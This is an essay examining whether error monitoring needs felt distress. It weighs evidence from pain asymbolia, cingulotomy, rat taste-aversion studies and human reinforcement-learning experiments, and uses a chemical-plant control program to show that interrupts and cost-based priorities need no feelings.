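Distress is hard to ignore. A cook who remembers on the bus that she left the gas on is too alarmed to think about anything else, and she gets off at the next stop. *The value of consciousness* (Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues, 2025) describes thirst in a similar way. Thirst becomes more unpleasant the longer a person goes without water, so it both signals that the body needs water and motivates the person to drink.

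They also discuss the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove. The hand moves before the burning pain begins, so the pain can't have caused the movement. In their account, pain matters because it teaches the person not to touch the stove again. Slips in the flanker task may be similar. The correction probably begins too soon for distress to have caused it, but distress could still affect what the person does next.

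Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry (2022), in *Consciousness matters*, make the more ambitious argument that an agent that felt nothing would not care about anything and would have no reasons of its own to act. They ask readers to imagine earning money that they could watch accumulate but never spend. Most people would not bother to earn it. In their view, a learning algorithm is always in this position, because its reward determines what it does but is worth nothing to it.

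Their own example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, shows the limits of this argument. They say it experiences nothing. If they are right, a system can pursue a goal extremely well without caring about it, though whether the goal is really the system's own is a separate question.

They also argue that zombies, which in philosophy are imaginary creatures that function just like people but experience nothing, would completely lack the motivation to do anything. But a zombie typist, by definition, reaches for the backspace key whenever a human typist would, so she has motivation if the word means whatever produces this behaviour. If it means felt motivation, she lacks it by definition, and we can't conclude anything from that about what correcting an error requires.

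A real patient, TN, seems to give Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry better support. Damage to the primary visual cortex on both sides had left him blind, but he could walk down a long corridor around obstacles. Even after people told him he could do this, he needed a guide in daily life. They conclude that he was unwilling to use his ability without visual experience. He may also have had little reason to trust information he could not inspect, but under either explanation he lacked visual experience rather than distress.

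Distress can also motivate the wrong behaviour. Moncoucy and colleagues point out that once feelings guide behaviour, people start to pursue the feelings themselves, as when they eat sugar their bodies don't need. By the same reasoning, someone who hates making mistakes can relieve her distress without fixing any, by leaving feedback unread or giving up tasks she might fail.

Another argument that error monitoring needs distress is that agents have to compare very different harms. A person who notices a typing error while a pan is burning has to decide which to deal with first. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry suggest that experience works as a "mental currency" for such choices, and *Consciousness at sea* (2025) quotes Veit's similar proposal that pleasure and pain evolved as a common currency for selecting actions.

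An agent with several goals needs a common scale to compare them, but the scale only has to rank the options, as prices do for bread and train tickets. This argument therefore supports negative evaluation but not distress. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry acknowledge that most models of decision-making treat value as a number and ignore its subjective side, but they object that these models don't explain where the numbers come from. For example, a person may like only one of two wines that contain the same calories.

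### How rats learn that sugar water is bad

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine set out a theory of where the numbers come from in a chapter of *Pleasures of the Brain*. The theory began with a holiday in Sicily, where Dickinson ate his first watermelon in a market in Palermo, loved it, and was violently sick that evening after too much red wine. A couple of days later he was thirsty and went back for more watermelon. His body had acquired an aversion to it on the first evening, but his plans did not change until he tasted the fruit and felt disgusted.

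Dickinson and Balleine conclude that two systems control behaviour. One consists of reflexes and habits, which the body's needs influence directly. The other makes plans from beliefs and goals but has no direct access to the body's needs, so it learns what something is worth from how that thing feels. They call this hedonic interface theory and have tested it on rats.

Thirsty rats learned to press a lever for sugar water, which was new to them, and then received an injection that made them mildly ill. Later they could press the lever again, but it gave no sugar water, so the test measured how much they wanted it rather than how they reacted to its taste.

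| Between the illness and the test | Lever-pressing at the test |
|---|---|
| The rats did not taste sugar water again | As high as if they had never been ill |
| They tasted it in another cage | Low |
| They tasted it in another cage after an anti-nausea drug | Higher than without the drug |

The rats seem to have needed to taste the sugar water again before they stopped working for it, and the drug weakened the effect of tasting it. This is good evidence that the reaction to a taste sets the value of a goal, but weaker evidence that the rats had to feel the reaction. The drug is known to reduce the visible signs of disgust, but rats cannot report nausea.

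Dickinson and Balleine accept that evolution could have connected the two systems without consciousness, as a factory sensor converts pressure into a number that a computer can use, but they claim only that it did not. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022) complicates their account by pointing out that when animals discover how nutritious a new food is, they come to want it much more or less, but their liking for it changes far less. Liking can therefore probably convey only part of what they have learned about the food.

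The theory also implies that an agent does not need to feel anything when it acts. Giving the rats the anti-nausea drug during the test made no difference to how much they pressed, which suggests that the planning system had already stored the new value. Likewise, a typist who has learned from unpleasant experiences that mistakes matter could now correct them without feeling anything. Dickinson and Balleine allow that goals can also get their value in other ways, so an experimenter's instruction to be accurate might be enough, even without the unpleasant experiences.

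### People choose what felt better

Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, tested whether feelings influence human choices over and above the rewards that cause them. In three experiments, people repeatedly chose between two pictures, won or lost small sums of money, and rated how they felt. The researchers estimated how much each choice depended on the money that a picture had brought and how much on the feelings that had followed it. Leaving out a term for people's tendency to repeat themselves, their formula was

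**Chance of choosing A over B = σ(β₁ × difference in past reward + β₂ × difference in past feeling)**

where σ converts any number into a probability and turns 0 into 0.5.

Both reward and feeling mattered in the first two experiments. But people's feelings depended largely on the money, so the ratings might just have captured something about reward that the model had missed. The third experiment, with 421 people, separated reward from feeling. Each trial began with a box showing an amount between a two-dollar loss and a two-dollar win. The participant then chose a picture. Half the time she received the amount in the box, whatever she had chosen, and the rest of the time she received the picture's own outcome, which was at most five cents either way.

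Winning five cents from a picture felt worse to people who had just missed winning two dollars than to people who had just escaped losing two, and those who had missed out also became less likely to choose that picture again. Feeling had a larger estimated weight in people's choices (0.51) than reward did (0.29). People would therefore choose a picture that had felt better by one standard deviation about 62 percent of the time if both pictures had paid equally well, and one that had paid better by one standard deviation about 57 percent of the time if both had felt the same.

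This is strong evidence that something closely tied to feelings influences human choices, but it does not show that people need feelings to choose well. Everyone in the experiments presumably had feelings, so there was no condition without them. Past reward also influenced choices separately from feelings. In the third experiment, the feelings were misleading, because missing two dollars had nothing to do with the picture. This cost people nothing because all the pictures had the same odds, but if one had paid better, their feelings could have led them to avoid it.

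The experiments also leave open what kind of affect produced the results. Parr and colleagues count the evaluation behind a feeling as part of the affective response, along with bodily changes and conscious experience. The brain might compare five cents with two dollars and use the result both to produce a feeling and to update the choice. In that case, negative evaluation would be enough to explain the data.

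The affective-signalling hypothesis is that unpleasantness increases control after a difficult trial. Even if this is true of people, another system might increase control in some other way, so research on the hypothesis has the same limit.

### An interrupt, a priority and a cost

Engineers can build the useful functions of distress separately. Suppose a computer controls a chemical plant, and a sensor reports high pressure in a tank. The computer estimates a 2 percent chance that the tank will burst within the hour, which would cost a million euros. At the same time, the plant is running out of labels, which would cost 300 euros. The program could respond like this:

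1. The pressure reading interrupts whatever the computer was doing.
2. The computer deals with the tank before the labels, because the expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 euros and not 300.
3. Shutting down would cost 5,000 euros, which is less than 20,000, so the computer shuts the plant down.

The computer has an interrupt, a priority and a common scale, and it uses the same kind of calculation as the rule for deciding when a model's answer is worth checking. Nothing in the program refers to a feeling. *For a science of layered mechanisms* (2014) makes this point against people who equate motivation with pleasure, asking why models of goal-directed machines work without pleasure if pleasure is necessary.

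An objector may reply that the computer already finds the outcome bad if it treats the program's 20,000-euro cost as something to avoid, since it would have no reason to avoid a mere number.

The second half of this objection is right, but it shows only that the program evaluates some outcomes negatively. A burst tank is bad for the task, and the program treats it as bad. It may also be bad for the owners and the people nearby. But the program doesn't represent the computer as something that could be better or worse off. Even if the explosion would destroy the computer, the calculation would not include that loss unless a programmer had added it.

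In people too, what is bad for the task can differ from what is bad for the agent. A smoker who fumbles with her lighter has made an error, and she corrects it by trying again, even though she may know that she would be better off without the cigarette.

If the objector counts failing at anything one is trying to do as bad for oneself, then "bad for oneself" just means having an unmet goal, which the plant's computer can also have. To make a stronger claim, the objector would need to show that monitoring gets worse when an agent treats an error as wrong but not as a harm to itself. The experiments with money and social evaluation don't test this. They show that the ERN grows when people have more to lose, which doesn't establish that people would stop catching errors if nothing were at stake for them.

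A robot could also represent errors as bad for itself in a modest sense. It might track its battery level and damage, predict that a wrong turn will make it fall down the stairs, and turn back to protect itself. This behaviour alone wouldn't show whether the robot feels anything.

### Pain that people notice but do not mind

Some patients notice pain without minding it, so studying them is an obvious way to test what minding adds. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* traces this condition, pain asymbolia, to a woman Schilder and Stengel described in 1928. She could tell sharp objects from dull ones anywhere on her body but did not recognise a painful stimulus as unpleasant. Doctors have reported only about 30 cases since.

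*Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans, 2024) compares asymbolia with other conditions in which parts of the normal response to pain are missing. The table summarises them and adds cingulotomy, an operation on the cingulate cortex and the nerve fibres beside it.

| Condition | What people keep | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Pain asymbolia | Recognising that a stimulus is painful | Distress, pulling away, learning to protect themselves |
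| Lobotomy for chronic pain | The intensity of the pain, automatic reactions to it | Being troubled by it |
| Cingulotomy | Sensing where the pain is | Much of their concern about it |
| Inborn insensitivity to pain | Distress at the sight of an injury | Feeling injuries, motivation to avoid them |

Pain asymbolia looks like good evidence that an error signal is not enough on its own. In 1988, Berthier and colleagues described six patients who knew when something was painful but did not pull away and seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. Moncoucy and colleagues take such cases to show that pain protects people only because it feels bad.

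However, these patients lost several things at once. Five of the six also failed to react to verbal threats, so they may have had trouble evaluating danger in general. The philosopher Colin Klein has argued that people with asymbolia lose the sense that the pain is their own. On his interpretation, they lack the sense that the pain is bad for them, which may be why it doesn't distress them. In an earlier paper, *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* (2020), Gerrans similarly suggests that the brain normally represents an injury in terms of its effects on the self and its prospects.

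Lobotomy separates distress from at least some protective behaviour. Patients said that their pain was as intense as before but no longer troubled them, yet their automatic reactions to painful stimuli were normal or even exaggerated. People born insensitive to pain lack the pain signal but can still be distressed by injuries they see. Their capacity for distress is little use without the signal, because they burn themselves and don't notice until they smell the burning.

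The evidence on asymbolia is also fragile. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that Berthier's patients had recently had strokes and that the damage often spread well beyond the insula, the region researchers usually blame. Nobody has replicated the finding after damage to the insula. The paper's patient had lost much of the insula, ACC and amygdala on both sides of the brain, and still found pain unpleasant.

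Even a perfect case of asymbolia would be weak evidence about how people notice slips. The point of avoiding injury is to protect oneself, so a person who doesn't represent an injury as bad for herself no longer grasps why she should avoid it. But to notice a wrong key press in a flanker task, a person only needs to know that the letter called for the other key.

### Cutting the cingulate cortex

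Cingulotomy is more relevant to the question because it damages part of the region that probably helps produce the ERN. Surgeons perform it on both sides of the brain, usually for severe pain or OCD that has not responded to other treatment. *Neurosurgical treatment for addiction* describes a 1962 report by Foltz and colleagues on 16 pain patients, five of whom had the operation on only one side. Fourteen of the 16 were addicted to narcotics, and three days after the operation they no longer needed the drugs.

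*Pain Perception and Modulation* (2025) likewise concludes that damage to the ACC reduces the emotional side of pain and spares the sensory side. If distress were essential for monitoring in general, people who lose much of their distress should leave many more mistakes uncorrected. In *The cingulum bundle*, Bubb, Metzler-Baddeley and Aggleton (2018) are struck by the lack of obvious cognitive changes after cingulotomy. But more careful testing has found specific problems with attention and cognitive control, and patients also seem to attend less to negative states.

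Results in OCD are similar. *Circuit-based neuromodulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2026) reports that 56 percent of an early group of 32 patients were well or improved after surgery. Tests decades later found no obvious deficits. In a later group of 64, about two thirds improved at least partly, but the surgery apparently made behaviour less spontaneous. This gives some support to the idea that feelings get people to act in the first place, though the surgery may have reduced spontaneity in other ways.

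Tests of how patients adjust to difficult trials are more relevant to monitoring. In 2012, Sheth and colleagues reported that cingulotomy abolished the usual adjustment. But the patients had done the task before surgery, so they were more practised afterwards. Van Steenbergen, Haasnoot and colleagues (2015), in *Practice explains abolished behavioural adaptation after human dorsal anterior cingulate cortex lesions*, tested people before and after a dummy treatment and concluded that practice may explain the loss. Boschin, Brkic and colleagues (2016), in *Distinct Roles for the Anterior Cingulate and Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortices During Conflict*, gave six patients with frontal damage a card-sorting task with two competing rules. Those with more damage to the ACC adjusted normally, whereas damage to the side of the prefrontal cortex abolished the adjustment.

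These results count against the view that people need an intact ACC to adjust. They are less informative about distress, because patients who mind pain less may still be annoyed by a slip. If monitoring got worse after the surgery, we could not tell whether the patients lacked distress or the error signal itself, since the same tissue may contribute to both. If patients clearly minded their errors less but monitored them as well as before, that would be much stronger evidence that monitoring doesn't require distress. The same would be true if Maier's patients with rostral ACC damage, who noticed their errors normally, were shown to mind them less.

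### Whether evolution had a cheaper way

Those who think error monitoring requires distress can make a more modest claim. An engineer can build a system that penalizes errors without feeling anything, but evolution had to work with brains, and perhaps brains had no easier way to make an animal take its mistakes seriously. Moncoucy and colleagues, who argue along these lines, grant that unconscious systems could in principle do everything they attribute to feelings, but think this would have required a different evolutionary history.

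This claim could be true. It would explain why errors feel bad to people, but it wouldn't mean that error monitoring in general requires distress. Similarly, birds evolved feathers and need them to fly, but bats fly without them.

The claim that error monitoring in the brain requires errors to feel bad faces some contrary evidence, since people can stop a wrong movement without noticing it. The brain seems able to make this fast kind of correction without distress. Dickinson and Balleine also think habits can form without conscious feelings. The claim is more plausible for slower kinds of control, such as deciding to give up a plan that keeps failing.

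Experiments on unconscious learning bear on these slower kinds. Moncoucy and colleagues cite a series in which Skora and colleagues found that people could not use rewards to learn which action to take unless they consciously saw the shapes that signalled it. This suggests that some human learning depends on consciousness. But Skora's team hid only the shapes and did not alter the feelings that followed the outcomes. A closer test would let people see everything, reduce the unpleasantness of bad outcomes, and check whether people still learned from them.

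Studies of other species could also help. Rats will put up with cold to reach tastier food, and many researchers treat such trade-offs as a sign of feeling. If animals that never make such trade-offs corrected their errors just as well, feeling would seem less essential, at least for simple corrections. The claim about what is "cheaper" is harder to test. It assumes that feeling is one mechanism among others and needs its own energy or nerve cells, and nobody knows how to measure how much it needs.

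### If felt qualities are an illusion

According to illusionism, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish, experience only seems to have special felt qualities. Illusionists accept that people suffer, and that a typist who says a mistake felt awful is in a real state with real effects. But they deny that this state has an inner quality of awfulness beyond how her brain represents it.

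*Representationalism can connect neuroscience and philosophy* (2026) quotes Dennett's comparison of consciousness to a "user illusion", such as a folder on a computer screen. The machine contains no folder, but the picture helps people use it. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry describe the illusion as having no effects, but illusionists need not agree, since clicking on the folder does something. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (2025) recounts that Dennett wanted researchers to ask "then what happens?" about any conscious event.

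If illusionism is true, the claim that error monitoring needs felt distress is a claim about how a system represents its own states. After a mistake, a person's brain may represent her reaction as unpleasant, which could help her remember the mistake, tell others about it or avoid similar situations. Researchers could in principle test whether she monitors errors worse without that representation. The fastest corrections probably don't need it, because the brain has to react to an error before it can represent the reaction.

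The difference between a negative evaluation and badness for oneself then matters more. Someone who believes in felt qualities can say that the plant's computer differs from a person chiefly because nothing hurts it. An illusionist has to find the difference in what each represents. The computer represents a loss of 20,000 euros, while a woman who loses the same amount through her own mistake also represents whose money it was, what she had planned to do with it and how much harder the next year will be.
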